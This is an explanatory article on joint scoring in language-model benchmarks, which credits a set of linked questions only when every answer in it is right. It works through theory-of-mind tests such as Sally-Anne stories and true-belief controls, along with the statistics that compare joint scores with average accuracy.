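# Joint scoring of paired easy and hard questions in tests of language-model reasoning

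## What a joint score is and what an average can hide

Joint scoring is a way of marking benchmarks, the tests that researchers give to language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude). A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with known answers. Researchers usually report aggregate accuracy, also called average accuracy or question-level accuracy, which is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. For a joint score, they group linked questions into sets and report the share of sets in which the model got every question right. A model that gets three of the four questions in a set right receives no credit for that set.

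A linked set can be as small as two questions, such as an easy one and a hard one about the same material. The test's designers rank the questions by a rule they state in advance, such as the number of reasoning steps each one needs, not by how models score on them. A set can also include every question about one short story, which makes the joint score a story-level score.

Suppose two models each take a benchmark of 100 pairs, 200 questions in all, and each answers 150 of them correctly.

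| | Pairs with both right | Pairs with exactly one right | Pairs with neither right | Aggregate accuracy | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75 | 0 | 25 | 75% | 75% |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 75% | 50% |

The two models have the same average. Model A's 50 mistakes fall in 25 pairs, with both answers wrong in each, while Model B's 50 mistakes are spread over 50 pairs. Model A therefore has 75 complete pairs and Model B has 50, which are the most and the fewest possible for a model with 150 right answers across 100 pairs.

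Whether Model A is better than Model B depends on how the two questions in each pair are related. If someone had paired the questions at random, Model B's joint score of 50% would mostly reflect which questions happened to be put together. The lower score is informative when one answer affects how we should interpret the other. It also matters which question in a pair Model B got wrong. If it got the easy question right and the hard one wrong in all 50 split pairs, that is what we would expect from a model of middling ability. If it got the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong, there is a problem, because the hard question should require everything the easy one does and more. The joint score is 50% in both cases, so it should be reported with the separate accuracies on easy and hard questions.

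An experiment with small children and two dolls gave psychologists a good reason to link questions long before language models existed.

### The Sally-Anne story

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, tested it in 61 children with a short puppet scene. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks:

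- **Belief:** Where will Sally look for her marble? (In the basket.)
- **Reality:** Where is the marble really? (In the box.)
- **Memory:** Where was the marble in the beginning? (In the basket.)

The belief question is the one of interest, but a correct answer to it proves little on its own. A child who missed the switch would also say "the basket", and would be right without considering what Sally believes. So Baron-Cohen and colleagues in effect set a joint requirement, drawing conclusions from the belief answer only if the child also answered the reality and memory questions correctly.

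Every child answered both control questions correctly on both trials, so the experimenters could take the answers to the belief question at face value. Of the 27 preschool children without a diagnosis, 23 passed the belief question on both trials, as did 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome. Of the 20 autistic children, 16 failed it on both trials, and all 16 pointed to where the marble really was. In the second trial, the marble was moved to the experimenter's pocket instead of the box. The children who failed pointed to the pocket, which rules out a habit of pointing at the box.

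Sally has a false belief, because what she believes differs from the facts. If she had stayed and watched the move, she would have had a true belief. "Where will Sally look?" is a first-order question because it is about what one person thinks. "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is second-order because it is about what one person thinks another person thinks. In experiments by the psychologists Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer, children of six and seven could answer second-order questions, a few years after most children can answer first-order ones.

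### Why the test needs a true-belief version

Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, rewrote the scene as short texts for computer programs. In their example, the milk starts in the fridge and Anne moves it to the pantry. The versions differ in who sees what. In the true-belief story, Sally is in the kitchen when Anne moves the milk. In the false-belief story, she has already left. In the second-order false-belief story, Sally leaves, Anne moves the milk and leaves too, and then Sally returns and sees the milk in the pantry, since all containers in these stories are transparent. Anne therefore wrongly believes that Sally still thinks the milk is in the fridge.

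The correct answers run as follows.

| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: Where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Reality: Where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| First-order: Where will Sally look for the milk? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Second-order: Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

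A program that answers "fridge" to every question gets three out of four right on the false-belief story, so its aggregate accuracy would be 75% on a benchmark made up only of such stories. The score of a program like this, which ignores the story, is called a constant-answer baseline. The program's story-level score would correctly be zero, because it misses the reality question every time.

But a slightly less crude program can meet this requirement. It gives the current location when the question contains the word "really", and the original location otherwise. This program answers all four questions about the false-belief story correctly, and would have a story-level score of 100% on a benchmark of such stories, without ever checking whether Sally left the room. It fails on the true-belief story, where both belief answers should be "pantry" but it answers "fridge". Requiring every answer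 about one story to be right is therefore not enough when all the stories follow the same pattern. The true-belief version acts as a control on the story, much as the reality question is a control on the belief answer.

Language models have made this very mistake. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, gave ChatGPT a story in which Natalie puts a ring in box A and leaves, and Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT correctly answered that Natalie would look in box A. Then they removed Natalie's exit, so that she was in the room throughout. ChatGPT still chose box A, and explained that Natalie had not witnessed the move. Shapira and colleagues think the likely cause is the model's exposure to the Sally-Anne test, which would make the false-belief version the familiar one. (The Clever Hans of their title was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic and was in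 fact reading the reactions of the people around it.)

This is one example from an early ChatGPT, so it illustrates the failure but doesn't show how common it was. The same team also wrote true-belief versions of a set of stories about labelled containers, which had previously included only false beliefs. Most of the newer models they tested did well on the true-belief versions. Such stories are still worth including because, without them, a reader can't tell from the scores whether a model follows Sally's movements or has learned the usual ending.

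### The proposal to pair easy and hard questions

Nematzadeh and colleagues had objected to tests that define success as one correct answer, but their own benchmark had only one question per story. Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, pointed out that a model might therefore do better on belief questions by doing worse on reality questions, and nobody would notice because the two kinds of question were never asked about the same story. In their benchmark, ToMi, they asked six questions about each story and measured what they called joint accuracy, which counts a story as correct only if all six answers are correct.

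The more general suggestion came in a preprint of May 2023, where Shapira and colleagues (2023) had tested 15 language models on six benchmarks of social reasoning. Their complaint was that aggregate results obscure how performance differs between questions of different types and complexity. They had seen some wide differences: GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 97.5% on standard stories about a moved object and 0% on versions in which the container was transparent. As a remedy they suggested that benchmark designers "pair a difficult question with an easy question" and require the model to answer both correctly. They likened this to the "joint score" in three existing benchmarks:

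- FauxPas-EAI, whose stories turn on tactless remarks
- Adv-CSFB, their own collection of false-belief stories and altered variants
- ToMi

The peer-reviewed version, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2024, has the proposal in the same words.

The proposal takes up only a few sentences in a discussion of findings. Shapira and colleagues ran no experiment on easy-hard pairs as such, and they gave no rule for deciding which question counts as difficult. The three benchmarks use the same all-or-nothing marking as the proposed pairs, but the likeness is otherwise loose. FauxPas-EAI has four questions per story and ToMi has six, and nobody had sorted them into an easy one and a hard one.

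For benchmarks where pairing is difficult, Shapira and colleagues recommended dividing the questions into groups, scoring each group separately, and judging the benchmark's difficulty by the lowest score. This would catch a model that does well on one type of question and badly on another, but it can miss the difference between Model A and Model B. Suppose that Model B gets only the easy question right in 25 of its 50 split pairs and only the hard question right in the other 25. It then scores 75% on both the easy and the hard questions, as Model A does, so the two models have the same lowest group score. Telling them apart requires looking at which answers occur together.

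### Who uses joint scores, and for what

Most users of joint scores so far are researchers who build benchmarks and must decide whether to credit a model with an ability. *HI-TOM* (2023), a benchmark of deeply nested belief questions, uses a stepped version of the score, in which a correct third-order answer counts only if the model also correctly answered the zeroth-order question (about plain fact), the first-order one and the second-order one on the same story. The reasoning is that each question builds on the one below it, so a correct third-order answer is hard to credit to the ability under test if the model got a lower-order question wrong.

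Models can score well even under strict marking. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the story-level score of Le and colleagues to 591 illustrated stories that cover desires, emotions and moral judgement as well as beliefs. Claude Opus 4.7 answered every question correctly for 93% of the stories that can be followed from the text alone, and GPT-5.4 did so for 87%. People reading the same kind of text scored 76%. But a story-level score is itself an average over stories, so it can hide differences between kinds of story. On the stories that combine beliefs with desires, Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 57%. People scored 25% on those stories, which may reflect the questions or the marking as much as anyone's understanding of other minds.

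Developers need to decide whether a model is dependable enough to use. A model that gets a simple task right most of the time can have a high average score and still be a poor choice for a job that repeats the task all day. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, groups 544 simple prompts into families of four related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and the related prompts in a family.

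## Choosing which questions to pair

The meaning of a joint score depends on why its questions were paired. There are at least five ways to link a pair, and this invented story illustrates four of them. Rosa leaves her umbrella in the hall cupboard and goes to work. While she is out, her flatmate Ken puts the umbrella in his car.

| Link | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension check and inference | Did Rosa see Ken move the umbrella? (No.) | Where does Rosa think the umbrella is? (In the cupboard.) |
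| Lower and higher order of belief | Change the story: Rosa looks back and sees Ken putting the umbrella in his car, but he doesn't notice her. Where does Rosa think it is? (In the car.) | Same changed story: where does Ken think Rosa thinks it is? (In the cupboard.) |
| True belief and false belief | Change the story: Rosa is still at home and watches Ken put the umbrella in his car. Where will she look for it? (In the car.) | Original story: where will she look for it? (In the cupboard.) |
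| One inference in two formats | Will Rosa look in the cupboard or in the car? | Where will Rosa look? |
| A problem, and the same problem plus a step | A notebook costs £3. How much do four cost? (£12.) | A notebook costs £3. Mia buys four and pays with £20. How much change does she get? (£8.) |

### What each kind of pair can show

A comprehension check is a question about a fact that the inference depends on. If a model correctly answers that Rosa didn't see the umbrella being moved from the cupboard to the car, but then answers that she thinks it is in the car, it has followed the story but failed to work out what she would believe. If it answers that she did see the move but still thinks the umbrella is in the cupboard, its answers conflict, and it may have got the second one right by recognising a familiar kind of story. We would expect a model that reasons from what Rosa saw to answer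 both questions correctly, but a model could also do so without connecting them.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, tested these two steps separately in eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. They first asked who had perceived each sentence of a ToMi story, or each remark in a conversation that people join and leave. On average, the models were right for 78% of the story sentences and 93% of the remarks. But they did worse on false-belief questions than on true-belief ones, even when the prompt included the correct list of who had perceived what. This suggests that the difficulty was in inferring what a character believes from what the character saw. False-belief scores rose when Jung and colleagues had the models list who perceived what, and then deleted everything the character had missed before asking about her belief. These scores are averages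 for separate tasks, so they don't show how often a model got both steps right for the same story.

When paired questions test different orders of belief, their correct answers should differ. If Rosa had not looked back, "the cupboard" would be correct for both questions, and a model that ignored Ken's point of view would pass. In the version where she looks back, that model answers "the car" twice and fails only the hard question. A model that always gives the umbrella's original location answers "the cupboard" twice and fails only the easy question, so its correct second-order answer deserves little credit. Getting both right suggests that the model is distinguishing Ken's view from Rosa's.

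A model can work out what Ken thinks Rosa believes without knowing what she really believes, so the first-order question is not a step towards the second-order one, although the stepped marking in HI-TOM treats it as one. Both questions do require the ability to attribute a belief to someone. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) provides some evidence for this shared requirement, having found that models reuse their internal representation of first-order belief when they handle nested belief. A first-order failure is therefore a reason to doubt a second-order success, but a weaker one than if the second-order answer depended on the first-order answer.

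Matched true-belief and false-belief stories, which BigToM also uses, help distinguish two opposite shortcuts. A model that always names the object's current location gets only the true-belief story right. A model that has learned how Sally-Anne stories usually end gets only the false-belief story right, and ChatGPT probably did this with Natalie's ring. In the simpler true-belief version, it said that she might eventually check box B, where the ring was, but that "her initial instinct would be to look in box A". Either shortcut gives an average of 50% and a joint score of zero over the two stories, so the separate accuracies are needed to tell which one a model is using. A model that gets both stories right can't be relying on either shortcut.

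Asking for the same inference in several formats tests stability more than skill. The multiple-choice version is easier only because it offers the answer, and a guesser will pick it half the time. A model that fails only the open question may be unable to produce an answer that it can recognise, or the marking program may have missed a correct answer in unexpected words. A model that fails only the multiple-choice version may have trouble with the format. Shapira and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes replied "none of the above" or "both" when told to pick an option. They also found that the effect of format depends on the benchmark. On SocialIQa, a set of questions about everyday social situations, GPT-4 scored 79% when it just picked an option and 72% when it reasoned step by step first. On ToMi, reasoning first raised its score from 70% to 73%. Passing in every format, which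 is part of what FANToM requires, shows that the model's answer doesn't depend on how the question was asked.

The clearest way to order two questions by difficulty is to make the hard one by adding a step to the easy one. For example, the easy question might ask what four notebooks cost at £3 each, and the hard one how much change Mia gets from £20 after buying them. It would be odd for a model to answer £8 to the hard question but fail to answer £12 to the easy one. It may have slipped, or it may remember the hard question from its training data. Failing only the hard question is unsurprising, because the model may be bad at subtraction, or may manage each step alone but not both together. Passing both shows that it can do these sums and combine them. In the ConsisEval benchmark, the hard problems likewise include the steps of the easy ones.

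### Easy for whom?

All five rules order the questions by what they ask for, not by how often people get them wrong. Human error rates can be badly misleading when the test-taker is a language model. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found words in word puzzles, such as "data" and "papa", that more than 80% of people got and that models missed more than 92% of the time. Conversely, in *The Shared Word* (2026), a test built from Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that people had got wrong in all three attempts. The researchers inspected those puzzles and found no single cause.

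How hard people find a question is a partial guide to how hard models will find it. Models in *The Shared Word* generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. But the relationship can hold overall and still fail for the questions a designer wants to pair. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) used French trivia questions labelled beginner, confirmed or expert, and average model accuracy fell from 60% to 52% to 48% across the three levels. On the topics that models knew least about, however, they stayed close to chance at every level, while the accuracy of the five French speakers who answered the same questions declined gradually. Pairing a beginner question with an expert question on those topics would give two questions that the models found equally hard.

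Having a model rank the questions by difficulty doesn't solve the problem. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' estimates of exam question difficulty with students' actual results. The models agreed with one another more than with the students' results, and larger models were not reliably better. A panel of models might therefore agree on a ranking that is wrong for people, and those results don't show that it would be right for the models themselves.

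Even a comprehension check can be the harder question in a pair. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on belief stories that psychologists had already used with people.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| False-belief stories | 77% | 98% |
| True-belief stories | 89% | 99% |
| Check questions | 30% | 67% |

When people answer almost all the belief questions correctly but miss a third of the checks, something is probably wrong with the checks or their marking. A joint score that required correct answers to these checks would depend mostly on the checks.

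Questions about false beliefs are often harder than questions about true ones, as is usually assumed. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) set tasks in which the test-taker had to act so that a character ended up with a particular belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high when that belief was false as when it was true, and people also found false beliefs harder to bring about. But people and the newer models did about as well with second-order beliefs as with first-order ones, while older models did worse on the second-order ones. So a rule can correctly pick out the question with more structure and still fail to predict which question gets more wrong answers. Designers can still use such a rule, as long as they don't change the easy and hard labels without saying so after seeing the results.

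### From a failed pair to a missing ability

If a model fails the easy question and passes the hard one, how confident we should be that it lacks something depends on how the questions are related. In the notebook example, we can be fairly confident that something is wrong, because the cost of the notebooks is a step in working out the change. If the questions only share a topic, the inference is very weak. A model might know which Australian state is the driest and be wrong about the country's capital. This would show a gap in its geography but give no reason to doubt its answer about the state.

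A model can also get an easy question wrong through a random slip. If a model has every ability the test requires but gets a random 2% of its answers wrong, it will miss only the easy question in about ten of 500 pairs, so one such example proves very little. ChatGPT's mistake about Natalie is persuasive mainly because it fits a pattern in other results, such as GPT-4's failures on stories with transparent containers. Shapira and colleagues generated answers to these altered stories several times and got similar results, but they had set the models' randomness to zero, which makes repeats likely to agree whatever the cause. Repeating the questions with new names, objects and wording would be a better test of whether a failure is a slip.

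A consistent failure can still have an innocent explanation, and the best evidence comes from children. From about age four, when they start to pass false-belief tests, many children begin to fail the true-belief version, and they keep failing it until they are eight to ten. In *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025) tested 165 children aged four to seven with short animations. In the basic version, a cat watches someone move a flower from one box to another, leaves, and comes back. When asked where the cat would look first, children who had already passed a false-belief test answered correctly only about 20% of the time.

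There are two main explanations. The psychologist William Fabricius and his colleagues think that young children don't yet understand beliefs and instead use a simple rule that anyone whose view of the scene has been interrupted will make a mistake. The cat left, so they expect it to go to the wrong box. Schidelko and Rakoczy think that the children understand beliefs but find the question bizarre. Everyone saw where the flower went, so on this view the children suspect a catch when an adult asks.

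To separate these, Schidelko and Rakoczy added a cow that had missed the move, and asked about both animals. The cow complicated the story but gave them a reason to ask about the cat. They also scored the two answers jointly, so a child had to get both right to pass. A child who follows Fabricius's rule should get the cow right and the cat wrong, and a child who always points to the flower's real location should do the opposite, so neither would pass. The children's pass rate was well above the 25% expected from guessing, even when the cat had left and come back.

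Fabricius has replied that the oldest children account for this result and that the four-year-olds were at chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko object in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (2026) that his reanalysis includes children who had failed the initial false-belief test. Among those who had passed it, every age group got at least 75% of the true-belief answers right. They allow that children might understand beliefs and still fall back on the simple rule at times. Whoever is right about the younger children, many children who failed the easy question in its usual form could evidently answer it once it made sense to ask.

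The wording of a question might also lead a language model to the wrong answer. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes an item from Adv-CSFB in which a hard drive contains audio files, "yet, confusingly", its label says "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, and the correct answer is that she believes him. A model trained to be helpful may instead take the word "confusingly" as a hint that somebody in the story is about to be confused, and answer incorrectly.

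Hu and colleagues also warn about extra demands unrelated to beliefs. In one altered story, Sam looks at a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A model that says Sam expects chocolate may be bad at reasoning about her beliefs, or it may have failed to use the fact that she can see through the plastic. People also do worse on such altered stories, although models do worse still. Hu and colleagues recommend spelling out these extra demands, adding controls for them, and measuring how people do instead of assuming they would be perfect. Asking the model whether Sam can see what is in the bag can serve as a control. If it says no, its wrong answer about her belief is weak evidence about its theory of mind.

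### What a pass leaves open

Shapira and colleagues describe solving a theory-of-mind benchmark as "necessary but not sufficient". On their view, a model that fails even one such task doesn't have theory of mind in general, while success on one task doesn't prove that it does. Taken literally, the claim about failure is too strict, because people fail some of these tasks and we don't conclude that they can't understand other minds. The claim is easier to defend if it applies only to consistent failure on questions that make no unrelated demands.

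Later evidence supports the second half. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained small models on 3,200 questions about stories with beliefs nested no more than three deep, then tested them on fourth-order beliefs. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 24% to 86%. Another small model improved from 41% to 79% on HI-TOM while its written reasoning became 88% shorter. Training the models on correct answers alone, with no reward for reasoning, often worked as well or better. Lu and colleagues suspect that the models learned rules that fit the structure of the benchmark stories.

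This evidence is only suggestive, because a model may reason internally even when its answer is short. Joint scoring is still limited, though, because a model that gets 94% of the easy questions and 94% of the hard ones right must pass at least 88% of the pairs, however it arrives at its answers. A pair can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut leads to a wrong answer on one of the two questions.

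Researchers disagree about how much this matters, partly because they want to know different things. Hu and colleagues distinguish between matching people's answers and matching the computation behind them. A program that looks up products in a table gives the same answers as someone who can multiply, but whether it has "learned multiplication" depends on which kind of match you mean. They argue that most claims that models have theory of mind rest on matching answers, while most claims that models lack it come from altered stories meant to expose a different computation, so both sides could be right. Hu and colleagues would rather study the computation, and they worry that companies will keep training their models on published failures until the failures disappear, without anything else changing.

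A joint score measures only a model's answers, so well-chosen pairs can rule out particular computations, such as always naming the original location, but can't identify the one the model is using. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open-weight models, also notes considerable debate about whether the false-belief task has construct validity for language models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as whether a test measures what it is intended to measure. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* cites some critics who argue that theory-of-mind benchmarks presume a self-consistency that models lack. If they are right, a split pair might show that the model is inconsistent but provide little evidence about whether it understands Rosa.

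*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports another objection, that most benchmarks test "literal" theory of mind (predicting what someone with a given belief will do) but not "functional" theory of mind (adapting to the person one is dealing with). The umbrella questions are all literal, so a model could pass every one and still explain something to Rosa as though she already knew it.

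### When there is nothing to pair

Some benchmarks have only one question about each situation, and writing a sensible partner for every question would mean building a new benchmark. In that case, evaluators can use the lowest score across groups of questions, as Shapira and colleagues recommended. On ToMi, GPT-3.5 scored 70% overall but 46% on the false-belief questions, a score they describe as close to random, so the score to use is 46%.

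In their other example, GPT-4 scored 79% on SocialIQa overall and did worse on questions about people other than the main character. The published paper gives the lower score as 74.5% in the text and 61% in a figure caption, so readers can't tell whether the gap is 4.5 points or 18.

The lowest score also depends on how many groups there are. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, and 200 questions are split into 20 groups of ten, there is about a 92% chance that it will score 60% or lower on at least one group through luck alone. It is safer to use a few large groups and to choose them before seeing the results.

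## Calculating the joint score and comparing it with average accuracy

The calculation starts from a table with one column per pair, where 1 means a right answer and 0 a wrong one. Multiplying the two entries in a column gives 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. The joint score is the average of those products. Here is an invented model's record on ten pairs.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
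|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Hard question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The model got 14 of the 20 questions right, so its aggregate accuracy is 70%, while its joint score is 50%. The calculation is the same for larger sets, with more numbers to multiply. If the sets differ in size, the two scores also weight them differently. A story with ten questions counts five times as much towards aggregate accuracy as a story with two, but both count equally towards the joint score.

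### What the separate accuracies already tell us

Let a be the accuracy on easy questions and b the accuracy on hard questions. These two figures alone limit the joint score to a range. The joint score can't be higher than the smaller of a and b, because a pair is complete only if both answers are right.

The lowest possible score comes from spreading the mistakes over as many pairs as possible. The invented model got 20% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones wrong. If those mistakes never fell in the same pair, they would spoil 60% of the pairs and leave 40% complete. In general:

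max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ joint score ≤ min(a, b)

The range can be narrow or wide for the same average, as two models with an aggregate accuracy of 75% show.

| | Easy accuracy (a) | Hard accuracy (b) | Lowest possible joint score | Highest possible joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal accuracies | 95% | 55% | 50% | 55% |
| Equal accuracies | 75% | 75% | 50% | 75% |

When the accuracies are unequal, knowing that the model got 55% of the hard questions right is enough to place the joint score within five points. The joint score could be anywhere in a 25-point range if the accuracies are equal. Models A and B, when each scores 75% on both kinds of question, are at opposite ends of that range. The lower limit is 50% in both rows because it depends only on the average, being twice the average minus 100%.

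The width of the range equals the smallest of four shares: easy questions the model got right, easy questions it got wrong, hard questions it got right, and hard questions it got wrong. In the unequal case, the smallest is the 5% of easy questions it got wrong. The range is widest, at 50 points, when both accuracies are 50%, and it almost disappears when the model gets nearly all or nearly none of the questions of either kind right. Pairing therefore adds the most information when a model gets many questions of each kind right and many wrong.

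This is a problem for designers who want the easy question to be very easy. A strong model will get almost all of those questions right, so its joint score will be close to its accuracy on the hard questions. The few pairs in which it gets only the easy question wrong may still be worth reading one by one, but they can't change the score much.

### The independence prediction

If the model's success on the easy question were independent of its success on the hard one, the expected joint score would be the product of the two accuracies, ab. This independence prediction is 56.25% for the model with 75% accuracy on both questions, and 52.25% for the model with accuracies of 95% and 55%.

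The actual joint score differs from the prediction by an amount that statisticians call the covariance:

joint score = ab + covariance of success across pairs

The covariance of two columns of numbers is the average of their products minus the product of their averages. When the columns contain only ones and zeros, the average of the products is the joint score, so the covariance is the joint score minus the independence prediction. The invented model has a joint score of 50% and an independence prediction of 80% × 60% = 48%, so its covariance is 2 percentage points. Model A's covariance was 18.75 points and Model B's was −6.25.

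A positive covariance means the model's mistakes tend to fall in the same pairs. We would expect this if both questions needed the same ability, but also if some stories were longer or more confusing than others. A joint score above the independence prediction is therefore weak evidence of a shared ability. A score below it is less common, and is a reason to look for a shortcut that leads the model to get one question right and the other wrong.

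Positive covariance seems to be common. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ConsisEval, reports that every model's consistency score was higher than its ordinary accuracy on easy questions. The consistency score is a model's chance of getting the easy question right, given that it got the hard one right, so it can exceed ordinary accuracy only if the covariance is positive.

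Small differences from the prediction may be luck. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 easy questions and 75 of 100 hard ones right. If success on one question in a pair is unrelated to success on the other, the model will usually get both right in 52 to 60 pairs. A joint score of 58% would then give no reason to think the two are related.

Models can also give different answers to the same question on different runs. Yang and colleagues therefore asked each question repeatedly, 20 times for one small model, to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. They then multiplied the two chances within each pair and averaged the products across pairs. For example, if a model has a 90% chance on both questions in one pair and a 10% chance on both in another, the products are 81% and 1%, and the joint score is 41%. Averaging first would give 50% for each kind of question and a product of only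 25%. Multiplying within a pair is valid only if the two questions are asked in separate prompts. If the model can see its first answer when it gives the second, evaluators have to count the runs in which both answers were right.

The independence prediction can also be misleading when the accuracies it is calculated from come from different tests. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) chained 1,200 pairs of school mathematics problems so that the answer to the first supplied a number for the second. They multiplied the model's accuracies on the separate problems to get an expected score, and called the difference between the observed and expected scores the "reasoning gap". Most models scored below the expected score.

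The gap between the observed joint score and the product of the separate accuracies is a covariance, a measure of how success on the two questions varies together, only if all three figures come from the same answers. Here, the separate accuracies came from problems asked alone, and the observed score came from prompts containing two. Hosseini and colleagues found that several models got the first problem wrong more often when a second one followed it, although the first didn't depend on the second. A model can therefore score below the product because the longer prompt made individual questions harder.

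A similar problem arises when a model gets several attempts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, show that requiring both answers to be right in the same attempt is stricter than letting the right answers come from different attempts. If a model has an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly in each of four attempts, it has a 68% chance of getting both right in the same attempt at least once, but an 88% chance of getting each right at least once. Anyone reporting a joint score based on repeated attempts needs to specify which of these counts as a pass.

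### Guessing and fixed answers

A model that guesses between two options gets each question right half the time, so it passes 25% of pairs. On these pairs, a joint score of 25% and an average accuracy of 50% both match guessing. The chance of passing by guessing is 6.25% for a pair of four-option questions and one in 64, or 1.6%, for a set of six two-option questions.

A joint score above 25% doesn't show that a model can do the hard questions. A model that always gets the easy question right and guesses the hard one has a joint score of 50% and an average of 75%. Its separate accuracies, 100% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones, show that it does no better than chance on the hard questions.

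A program that always gives the same answer can match the average accuracy of one that guesses but have a different joint score. Suppose the umbrella in Rosa's story moves from the cupboard to the car in half the pairs, and from the car to the cupboard in the other half. A program that always answers "in the cupboard" gets only the false-belief version right in the first half and only the true-belief version right in the second, so its accuracy is 50% on each version and its joint score is zero. A program that picks one of the two places at random for each question also averages 50% on each version, but it gets both right in about a quarter of the pairs.

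| | True-belief accuracy | False-belief accuracy | Aggregate accuracy | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "in the cupboard" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Random guess between cupboard and car | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Here the fixed answer can be detected from the joint score but not from the separate accuracies. If the umbrella had always started in the cupboard, the separate accuracies would have been 0% and 100%, which would have been enough to detect it.

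The faux pas benchmark FauxPas-EAI has a similar design. Shapira and colleagues describe 44 stories, of which 22 contain a tactless remark and 22 are equivalent controls. A program that always answers "yes" when asked if somebody said something they shouldn't have would be right for half the stories, but never for both a faux pas story and its control.

The reliable way to find the baseline for a program that always gives the same answer is to run it on the actual benchmark and score it like any other model. Multiplying its average accuracies can give a figure that is too high or too low. In the umbrella example, the product is 25%, but the joint score is zero. If both answers were "yes" in half the pairs and "no" in the rest, the product for a program that always said "yes" would still be 25%, but its joint score would be 50%.

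### Why larger sets exaggerate changes

The joint score predicted under independence falls quickly as sets grow, because each added question is another chance to fail. This table shows the expected joint score for a model that is equally accurate on every question.

| Accuracy on each question | Two questions | Four questions | Six questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 26% |
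| 90% | 81% | 66% | 53% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 74% |

With six questions per story, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% doubles the joint score, from 26% to 53%. The same rise lifts the joint score for pairs only from 64% to 81%. A score for stories with four questions is therefore not comparable with a score for stories with six, even if the questions are equally hard.

Real answers are rarely independent, so the table is only a guide. If a model gets 90% of each of six kinds of question right, its joint score can range from 40%, when no two mistakes fall in the same set, to 90%, when the mistakes on all six kinds fall in the same sets.

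### Sudden jumps

Researchers have argued for years about the kind of steepness seen in joint scores. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that seemed absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored.

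Their argument starts with tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. Suppose the chance p of getting each token right rises steadily with model size. If an answer counts only when all L of its tokens are correct, and the tokens are independent, the accuracy is p^L. As models grow, this can stay near zero and then climb steeply, even though p improves steadily throughout. A joint score has the same kind of effect, because it gives credit only when the model answers both questions in a pair correctly.

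Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing addition and multiplication. When an answer had to match exactly, the larger models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. When they rescored the same outputs by roughly how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the claims of sudden abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, relied on either exact matching or a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit.

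They acknowledged that tokens aren't independent, and *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also argues that errors at different points in an output are correlated. The correlation changes the shape of the curve but doesn't remove the basic effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues, without assuming independence, that steady progress can look like a sudden jump when a benchmark turns a continuous score into a pass or fail.

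Small tests make the problem worse. A model with a true joint score of 1.6% has about an even chance of passing none of 44 stories. It would then seem to have no ability, and a later model that passed a few stories would seem to be the first to have any. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly found that, with a larger set of arithmetic problems, even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance.

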